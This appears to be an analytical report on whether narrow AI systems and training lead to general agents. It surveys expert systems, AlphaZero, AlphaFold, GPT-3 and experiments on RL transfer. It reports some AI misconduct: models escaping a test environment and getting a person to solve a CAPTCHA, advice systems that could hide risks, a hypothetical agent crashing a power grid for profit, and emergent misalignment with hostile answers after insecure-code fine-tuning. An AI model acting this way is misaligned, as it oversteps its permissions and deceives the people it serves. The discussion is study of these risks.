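Suppose a grocery chain wants to know the storage temperature above which a cheese spoils within a week. The threshold lies somewhere in a ten-degree range, and the chain wants to find it to within a hundredth of a degree, or one part in a thousand of that range. To get one labelled point, someone stores a cheese at one temperature for a week and then checks whether it has spoiled.

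If the analyst picks n temperatures at random, the nearest one on each side of the threshold will typically be about 1/n of the range away, so she needs about 1,000 labelled points to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range. If she chooses each temperature herself, she starts in the middle. A spoiled cheese means the threshold is lower and a sound one means it is higher, so either result eliminates half the range. After k tests, 1/2^k of the range remains, and because 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests are enough. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives the general rule that a learner needs about 1/ε random labels to reach an error rate of ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about a million random labels or twenty chosen ones.

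Running fewer tests can take longer here, because each chosen test depends on the result of the one before. Ten tests take ten weeks, whereas a chain with enough refrigerators could run all thousand random tests in one week.

For some problems, choosing which tests to run does not reduce the number needed. Suppose a mould grows only within some band of humidity, which may be as narrow as a thousandth of the range. A test outside the band shows only that the band is somewhere else. By Dasgupta's argument, even a learner that chooses every test must try about 500 places to have an even chance of finding it. If the band covers a tenth of the range, about ten random tests should hit it, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains each edge then locates that edge in about ten more. According to *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, earlier theory had proved that choosing tests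 helps, but only for cases where the rate of mistaken labels stayed below some limit, and in practice there may be no such limit.

The cheese example is also compatible with Karnofsky's scheme. A program could display "test 5.0 degrees next", wait for a person to do it, and still need only ten tests. The benefit comes from choosing which data to collect, and a tool can do that as long as somebody runs the tests. A person can easily handle ten requests, but nobody could approve each of the millions of moves in AlphaGo's practice games. So the argument about learning is strongest where the argument about speed also applies.

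### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general ability does not require a single agent with broad goals of its own. He described a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited job. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can expand to cover any task that people want done. Drexler accepted that software would act and that some of it would consist of agents.

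Translation is his standard example. A translator would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is still to turn one text into another. Once it has finished a sentence, more money or a longer life would serve no purpose. Larger jobs break down into similar tasks. In engineering design, one component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into a specification, and others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. None of them is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Training them harder for efficiency should narrow their focus, because any computation beyond the task takes extra time.

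In discussing competition, Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and fast financial trading leave no time for people to approve each action, so rivals will hand those decisions to software. Strategy moves slowly enough for people to make the decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. For example, governments have spent decades revising their nuclear strategies, even though those strategies allow a response within minutes.

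Advice can be a way of controlling people. Suppose a result has value V if the client follows the advice and no value otherwise, and the client follows it with probability q. A system that maximises the expected value maximises q × V, and it can raise q by hiding the risks. Drexler proposes maximising V alone, so that persuading the client does not raise the system's score. This is a neat solution, but developers have to want it. He concedes that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful.

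The services model is weak because it rules out so little. Drexler says that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface, which might look from outside like a single general agent. He also accepts that someone could use the services to build a self-directed agent, and thinks someone probably will unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. His claim is therefore that such agents are unnecessary. Military and economic competition reward getting the work done, and in his view they give nobody a strong reason to want a system with open-ended goals of its own.

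### Discretion over means and discretion over ends

Branwen's arguments explain why people would let a system decide *how* to do something. In each example, a person or company has already decided *what* to do. The analyst who picks her own test temperatures didn't decide that cheese matters, and a ten-line program could pick them just as well. The chess programs took over choosing moves but never deciding to play chess. Buyers want a car that drives them to their destination, and they would value it less if it chose the destination. The same economic pressure that leads people to let software choose how to do a task therefore discourages them from letting it choose the task.

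Karnofsky took Google Maps as the model of a tool, but Branwen calls it a "secret agent" because its owner presumably tests variations on users continually and keeps whatever increases use and advertising revenue. The software's suggestions change the traffic, which changes how people use the software, and the owner adjusts it again. Google Maps may thus be part of a system that pursues a goal its users never asked for, although that goal, revenue, is the company's.

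*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. This too is a recommendation about how to achieve the goal, and the person can reject it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and another that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Nobody asked for either step, but both were ways to finish the assigned task.

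An argument that AI systems will gain discretion over their ends needs a further premise. One possibility is that broad goals leave the end partly undecided. "Find the threshold" is a complete goal, but "run the company well" leaves someone to decide how much profit to give up for goodwill, and a system that decides this has some influence over ends. Another possibility is that a system comes to pursue a means independently of the original goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources would be useful for a wide range of goals. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration, which practical tasks seldom need. His reply is convincing for translation but less so for a system told to keep increasing someone's wealth. Drexler himself describes how such a system might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.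 That system would be very dangerous, even though its goal would still have come from a person.

### From assigned tasks to invented goals

Robotics researchers have had to define these differences because they try to build them into machines. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), autonomy begins with systems that find the best way to do an assigned task, as reinforcement learning systems do. More advanced systems also invent subgoals. A robot assigned to clear a table might make opening the cupboard a subgoal and learn to do that separately. The robot decides how to divide up the task, but the final task stays fixed.

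Systems for open-ended learning, which have no particular task to solve, are at the top of the scale. Their designers reward them for novelty, surprise or improvement in skill. If the reward is the increase in a robot's success rate, stacking cups earns no reward while every attempt fails, a high reward while the robot is improving, and none again once it has mastered the skill. The robot will practise stacking cups for a while and then move on to something else, although its designers never specified either activity. Van Lier and colleagues describe even this robot as having an assigned task, which is to learn as much as possible. In their account, only full, human autonomy includes setting final goals, and they see only a remote possibility that a system might replace its assigned objectives during its work.

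A machine can't be ruled out as having goals of its own just because its designer supplied the first one, since evolution supplied hunger to people and they still have goals of their own. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes every autonomous system as starting with goals given by a programmer or by nature. On this account, an agent in the philosophical sense also develops new goals while pursuing the given ones, and which goals it develops depends on its history, abilities and surroundings. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try to crack open any object it finds. An octopus that has caught prey alongside certain fish may start looking for those fish when it hunts.

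The monkey is a better example than the octopus if it keeps cracking objects that it knows contain no food, because the activity then no longer serves its original purpose. The octopus's new goal still serves hunting, so it could be a subgoal, like opening the cupboard. This suggests looking in machines for a goal that began as a means and persists after it has stopped being useful. The argument doesn't rule out a machine developing such a goal, but it also doesn't show that a more capable machine will.

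Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied their account to the systems of 2024 and concluded that language models were not yet agents in this sense. Coscientist, which connects a language model to web search and laboratory equipment, could plan and carry out a chemical reaction with little help, but only after someone told it which reaction to perform. They found a closer match in a simulated town whose characters, each run by a language model, made plans and remembered what had happened to them. But each character began with a paragraph describing its identity and relationships, and the town's designers did not claim that the characters had genuine agency.

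### Where present agents fit

Karnofsky was right that reporting can be separated from acting. The same language model can suggest a command for a person to run, or be placed in a loop where software runs the command immediately. But tools are no longer the default at the frontier of development. *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that developers are trying to build agents because users want them, as Branwen predicted.

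Branwen's account also fits how these agents work. An agent investigating a fall in sales chooses which table to read, which calculation to run and when to stop, and each choice determines what it learns next. The account fits their training less well, because language models acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, from text they did not choose. Branwen partly anticipated this by calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and later noted how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training on prediction alone. Learning from fixed data therefore provided more of the models' ability, and more of the basis for agency, than a sharp contrast between tools and agents would suggest.

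The design of present agents is closer to Drexler's picture, since a user assigns the agent's goal. Akinrele and colleagues describe methods by which agents find subgoals, such as looking for patterns in records of earlier attempts or having one component plan while another acts. They judge that these agents still lack the internal drives needed for open-ended exploration. They also describe *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from its objective over a long task. Drift means that the assigned goal has less influence on what the agent does, but losing track of a goal is not the same as choosing a new one.

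Drexler was less accurate in expecting specialised components, since one general model can now translate, write software and analyse sales figures. His case for safety relied partly on keeping such abilities in separate, well-tested components, so it is weaker when a single model has them all. The limits on a current agent's work come mainly from the job someone gives it, and they loosen as users assign broader jobs with no end date.

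## What became of earlier narrow systems

Computers have done expert analysis since the 1960s, so there is a record of what happened to narrow systems after they succeeded. A successful program may come to do more kinds of work, which broadens the *product*. Or people may use the same method to build a different program for another job, which broadens the use of the *method* but leaves the original program as narrow as before.

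### DENDRAL and the expert systems

In 1965, the year in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years, a group at Stanford University began a more modest project. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth listed. The instrument for this, a mass spectrometer, breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and records how many fragments there are of each mass. A chemist then works out what molecule would have broken up that way. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe a program that did this in three steps:

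1. Plan: look for patterns in the data that indicate parts of the molecule, and treat these as constraints.
2. Generate: list every arrangement of the atoms that meets the constraints, without repeats.
3. Test: predict the spectrum of each candidate and rank the candidates by how well the predictions match the data.

The atoms of the amino acid threonine, for example, can join in 1,758 ways. General rules about unstable molecules cut these to 238, and the spectrum cut them to two. DENDRAL ranked the correct one first.

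Most of DENDRAL's accuracy came from rules that chemists supplied by hand, which took thousands of hours. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, estimated that rules specialised for one family of compounds could solve a problem up to 30,000 times as fast as the program's most general methods. They rated DENDRAL an expert on some families of molecules but "a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry.

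A second program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from molecules whose structure chemists already knew. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how it worked. The program first interpreted each point in the data as a possible breakage. It then searched for rules, starting from "anything breaks off anything" and making them more specific for as long as the evidence supported them. Finally, it merged rules that rested on the same evidence and revised those that the data contradicted. The resulting rules rivalled the experts' own, and for one family of ringed molecules they went beyond what chemists had worked out. Those results were published in a chemistry journal. But the researchers had fixed the form of a rule in advance, so the program could learn new facts about how molecules break only if they fit that form.

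DENDRAL's best-known successor was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it an outgrowth of DENDRAL because its designers reused what they had learned from that project, above all the practice of writing expert knowledge as if-then rules. DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry was useless for treating infections, so doctors had to supply new rules. MYCIN also kept its rules separate from its *inference engine*, the part of the program that chains rules together to reach a conclusion.

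*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts how a student, Bill van Melle, tested in 1974 whether the engine would work on another subject. He replaced the medical rules with fifteen rules about faulty car horns from a Pontiac service manual. The program diagnosed horns, but the test revealed places where its code used "organism" to mean "cause". The Stanford group then turned the engine into EMYCIN, a kit for building expert systems. In a sample session, the user builds a business adviser with a single rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. When the user then asks about an inventory problem, the adviser can't reach a conclusion because nobody has written a rule about inventory.

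The kit did make new systems much easier to build. PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from lung tests, combined MYCIN's engine with 55 new rules. It took less than 50 hours with a specialist and 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, it agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the two had to match. But neither PUFF nor MYCIN, which dealt with infections, could do the other's work. Feigenbaum called acquiring such specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem", partly because experts know more than they can readily put into words.

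DENDRAL did not spread far, even within chemistry. By 1993 the full package no longer ran, although companies still used some of its parts to search libraries of compounds. Lindsay and colleagues list many possible reasons, including cost and chemists' habits. They also point out that it helped only when it narrowed a problem to between a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand the problem was still unsolved.

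Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the same Stanford project, came closer to self-direction. Feigenbaum listed it among the group's surprises. AM started with about a hundred mathematical concepts, mostly to do with sets. It kept a list of possible investigations, scored each for likely interest and worked on the highest. It arrived at prime numbers without anyone asking for them. AM chose its own tasks, but Lenat had written the rules for what counted as interesting. Those rules suited sets better than numbers, so the discoveries soon dried up.

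### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had even less room to broaden, because its engineers built much of its chess knowledge into 480 special chips. It examined about 200 million positions a second. For each possible move, it looked at the replies, then the replies to those, and skipped any line of play that could not affect its choice. It scored the position at the end of each line by adding up features such as the king's safety, weighted by importance.

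Deep Blue's team, not the machine itself, adapted its play to Kasparov during the match. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) mentions that the team changed the weights of the positional features between games. The chips also had a connection through which the team could add external circuits to recognise new features if an opponent found a weakness, but the team did not use it in 1997.

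IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so nobody tried very hard to broaden it. The strongest programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, later used similar search methods, with many adaptations by hand. Critics of the first-step fallacy are right that Deep Blue led to nothing more general, but its builders put in the knowledge themselves, and a program that learned its knowledge might behave differently.

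### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned most of its knowledge. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 started from about 30 million positions in human games. The next year AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games and became stronger. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed what was left of the special treatment of Go. The result was AlphaZero, which trains as follows:

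1. A neural network with random settings receives a board position. It produces a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate v of the final result.
2. A search plays out many possible continuations from the position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried. The share of attention each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it takes account of what might happen later.
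3. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the quantity l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The formula for l has three terms, none of them specific to Go. The first is large when the network wrongly predicted the winner. The second is large when the probabilities it initially gave the moves differed from the search results, and the third discourages large network weights. The network thus learns to predict without searching what previously took a search to find, and the next search starts from better predictions.

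AlphaGo Zero already worked in roughly this way, and the changes that made the method fit other games were quite small:

- AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, since it assumed that every game has a winner. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, which allows for draws.
- A Go position means the same if someone rotates the board or reflects it in a mirror, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training examples out of one. In chess, pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero gave up this trick.
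- AlphaGo Zero replaced its current player only when a new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero updates a single network continually.
- AlphaZero used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. After full training, it played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against the best available programs. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, and won 90, drew two and lost eight against Elmo at shogi. At Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, even without using rotations and reflections of the board. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess players objected that the conditions handicapped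 Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and little memory. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. That fairly describes the training method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not even express a common shogi move, in which a player puts a captured piece back on the board. It went through 700,000 rounds of training on 4,096 chess positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. This training made it superhuman at chess but gave it no ability at the closely related game of shogi.

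AlphaZero also needed the rules, because its search had to work out what the board would look like after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learned to predict which effects of its moves mattered for the score. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, again with a separate network for each. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points. A person can guess that a key is worth having, but MuZero had only the score to learn from, and random play almost never reached the key.

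Researchers have since applied the method well beyond entertainment, to problems they could turn into games with a clear score. In 2022, AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game that penalised each extra step, and it found methods that mathematicians had missed. In 2024, AlphaProof applied the same kind of training to a language model that wrote mathematical proofs, using software to check them. In each case, people recognised that the problem could be treated as a game and defined the moves and the score, and the chess network did not take on the new problem itself.

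### AlphaFold

Like DENDRAL, DeepMind's AlphaFold infers the structure of molecules from indirect evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain's sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

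AlphaFold 2's designers built some knowledge of geometry and biology into the network, but it learned most of what it needed from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined. At a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that the organisers had kept secret, its typical error was about the width of an atom. DeepMind later published its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

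DeepMind's extensions of AlphaFold stayed within molecular biology, and each needed its own engineering, though less than starting afresh would have. To predict how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules, DeepMind redesigned much of the network and retrained it on such combinations, producing AlphaFold 3. To predict which mutations cause disease, it adapted the network and trained it further on data about common and rare mutations.

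The comparison with DENDRAL suggests that something besides hand-entered knowledge kept earlier systems narrow. AlphaFold and AlphaZero both learned from data, yet both stayed specialised. Some of their components have been used more widely. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on *attention*, a method for determining which parts of a network's input are relevant to one another. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, and it is also central to the language models in the GPT series.

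### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The objective of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was as narrow as AlphaZero's. For a text made up of words w₁, w₂ and so on (strictly, words and pieces of words), training reduces

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

P is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. L is small when the model usually gives that word a high probability. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, which it chose by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. The pages covered almost every subject that people discuss online.

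OpenAI then tested GPT-2 on tasks it had never trained the model to do, including summarising and translating, and the model showed some ability at both, though the results were poor. When researchers added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a summary, to the end of an article, the model produced something like a summary, barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Given examples of French sentences with their English translations, it could translate a little. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, although its 40 gigabytes of training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

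For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the objective and almost the same design. It made three main changes:

- The network grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers to 175 billion.
- The training text grew to some 300 billion words and word pieces, from a filtered copy of much of the web together with books and Wikipedia. About 7% of the words were in languages other than English.
- The model could take in twice as much text at once, which left more room for worked examples in the prompt.

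GPT-3's score for translating French into English rose to 39.2 when the prompt contained examples. On a test of general knowledge, it answered 64% of questions correctly with no examples and 71% with 64 examples. It added two-digit numbers without error, got about 80% of three-digit sums right, and got more than 90% of five-digit sums wrong. It also did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

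Chollet worried that a model tested on few-shot learning might already have been trained on the task. OpenAI checked this for arithmetic by searching the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems, and found only 17. The training text certainly contained a great deal of other arithmetic, so addition was not new to the model, but the model can't have copied most of the answers from it.

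Current models far exceed these scores. Their developers still began by training them to predict text, then added training on people's ratings of answers, which led to ChatGPT in 2022, and later on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They also connected the models to tools, which turned them into agents. GPT-3 already differed from the other systems in an important way, because a user could switch it from translation to arithmetic by typing something else. Engineers had to write 55 rules to apply MYCIN's engine to lung disease, and DeepMind had to train a new network for AlphaZero to play shogi.

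GPT-2's breadth came from the variety of its training text. It did not begin as a narrow product, such as a French translator, and gain other abilities through use.

### What a handful of histories can prove

The table compares what people put into each system with what they later took from it.

| System | Built in by hand | Learned | What others reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Chemists' rules and a generator of structures | Some rules, through Meta-DENDRAL | If-then rules, with new knowledge for each subject |
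| Deep Blue | Features of chess positions, search, chips | Little | Little beyond general search techniques |
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | How to judge positions and moves | The training method, wherever there was a clear score |
| AlphaFold 2 | Some geometry and biology | How sequence relates to shape | The network, after redesign or retraining, within biology |
| GPT-3 | The network's design and the choice of text | Patterns in text on many subjects | The training method, and the trained model itself |

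Few narrow programs gained new uses after they were finished, but several of the methods used to build them were later applied to other tasks. Only one of these methods, training on varied data, produced a single program with many uses. The others produced additional narrow programs, each costing less to build than the last.

Varied text was not enough without a large network. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the GPT-3 project on the same mixture of text. The second largest, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and the smaller ones did worse. AlphaZero's billions of chess positions suggest that a large quantity of data is not enough without variety either, but this inference is weaker because AlphaZero's network was small by comparison.

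GPT-3 shows that training on one narrow objective can produce more than one narrow skill, and DENDRAL shows that a program that automates expert analysis won't necessarily broaden on its own. But five histories can't show how often narrow systems lead to general ones, because these five are famous for having succeeded. Historians rarely write about the many programs that sorted post or flagged suspicious payments for twenty years and did nothing else, and including those would make broadening look even rarer.

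The selection also makes it hard to say why most products stayed narrow. IBM wanted to win a chess match and DeepMind wanted to predict protein structures, and neither had much reason to make its program do anything else. If nobody tried to broaden a product, the fact that it stayed narrow is weak evidence that it could not have been broadened. Expert systems are better evidence, because the Stanford group looked for ways to extend them and still found that every new subject needed its own rules.

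Differences in computing power also make this history hard to interpret. GPT-3 had vastly more computing power than DENDRAL, which at one stage ran over a long-distance telephone line, but it also had a different kind of data and a different way of learning. The history doesn't show how much each of these contributed, because they all changed together. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one at a time and measure performance on tasks outside the training set, as later experiments on transfer have tried to do.

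## Training experiments: does practice on one kind of task improve others?

In the simplest experiment, researchers train one of two copies of a model on a single kind of task, then test both copies on other tasks. Any difference between them must come from the training. Since early 2025 researchers have run many of these experiments, usually training on mathematics because software can check the answers. Most used small models that anyone can download and retrain, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models and training runs of the leading companies.

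### Practice on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The table gives scores out of 100.

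| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two methods improved mathematics by similar amounts, but imitation made the model worse at programming and at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Most did not carry their gains over to other subjects, but those trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better than those trained by imitation. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens text the model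 already produces, so it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, it mainly changed how often the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

Some of these gains are probably less impressive than they look. A pretrained model often fails a test because it rambles or formats its answer wrongly, and practice at answering any kind of question would help with that. The very low starting scores for planning and conversation suggest this problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that better formatting accounted for most of the improvement from short training runs, and that longer runs added a modest gain in reasoning.

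Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 existing models with the versions from before their reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects each model had practised and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The results varied a lot between models, with six improving in subjects they had not practised and eight getting worse even in those they had.

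Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment is more informative. They trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems: one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. Practice on mathematics improved programming, but practice on either lowered accuracy on questions about law, finance and medicine. The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions in general. The researchers suggest that mathematics and programming share a style of reasoning with exact rules and definite steps, while a question about a contract has little in common with one about a drug. That would explain why the third copy did not improve at knowledge questions in general, but not why its accuracy on them fell while its mathematics improved.

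The starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Huan and colleagues began with a model that still had a lot to learn about answering questions, whereas the small model in the controlled experiment had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's solutions. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, accuracy in other subjects rose by 1.4 points instead of falling by 1.8. With both starting models, the change in mathematics accuracy was about five points better than the change in other subjects.

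Practice on one task can also teach habits that hurt performance on others. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048 by 2.7 points. *Gym-V* attributes such losses to default strategies from the training game that fail in the other game.

### More reliable or more able?

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may do more consistently what it could already do sometimes. To tell these apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

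pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can raise a model's average score when it gets one try per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one try per problem, its average rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 tries, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem at least once, because its chance of failing every time is 0.95^64, or about 4%. The trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B, so its average is about 50%.

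In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
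| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They saw the same reversal in programming and in problems with pictures. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among the 23. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers checked solutions by hand. Among the hardest school mathematics questions that the models solved, the original had found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 and the trained version for 23 of 25.

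Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models more reliable but gave them no new reasoning ability. AlphaZero could start from random moves because a board position allows relatively few moves, but random text almost never contains a correct proof. A language model therefore has to explore near the text that pretraining made likely, and training rewards the correct solutions it finds there. By contrast, imitating a stronger model raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at every value of k, because the solutions came from outside the model being trained.

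The main opposing result comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for much longer training. The argument for it, as summarised in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of problem and stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL's developers reported that, after longer training on unfamiliar tasks, the model solved problems that the original model had failed even with many attempts. But *BroRL* (2025) found that progress from longer training levelled off after about 3,000 steps, with the average mathematics score going only from 61.7 to 62.1 and then to 62.0. Letting the model make 512 tries at each problem instead of 16 produced further gains.

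*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how pass@256 can fall even if a model is learning to solve new problems. In training, a model typically makes about eight tries at each problem. If one succeeds, the chance of success on each try is probably near 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's favoured solutions more likely at the expense of alternatives that other problems may need.

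Chen and colleagues followed individual problems to test this. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but a larger number became unsolvable for it. They then trained a model only on problems where all eight tries had failed. Such training can only make the failed answers less likely, which makes other answers more likely. It raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult tests.

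This shows that a fall in the total doesn't rule out new abilities, but it is weaker evidence that these abilities were new. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the seemingly new solutions may have been rare ones that training made common. The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search collections of documents. Training raised the best score among k tries for every k, and the trained agent answered some questions that the original had failed 16 times, though those questions were not used in training.

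Whether a model already has an ability can also depend on how someone runs it. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave a model 192 tries at each of 50 hard problems and counted a problem as solved only if another model judged the reasoning valid three times out of three. When the model answered without first reasoning at length in writing, it solved 5 problems before reinforcement learning and 26 after. But the original model could solve 25 when it was allowed to reason at length first, and reinforcement learning with long reasoning raised this only to 30.

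The experiments support Yue and colleagues on the main effect of ordinary training runs, but not their stronger claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Still, greater reliability can matter as much in practice as a new ability. A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, and for a judgement task an expert would have to read 256 reports. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task correctly about 12% of the time, but at 99% per step this rises to about 82%.

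### Combining skills

Open-ended work requires a system to combine skills. Explaining a fall in sales, for example, might take a database query, a statistical test and some knowledge of suppliers. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, and then tested them on problems that needed two of those skills together. The models mostly failed. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

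Practice at combining skills works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A small model trained on two-part problems scored 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part combinations to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Without them, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had each separate skill. An earlier experiment, mentioned in the paper, did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so the need for examples may depend on the task.

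*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in models whose training data was fully controlled, reinforcement learning carried a skill into an unfamiliar context only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that context. A developer who wants a broad system would therefore do better to add variety than to add more problems of the same kind.

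### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can broadly change its conduct, not just its skills. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. It also began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

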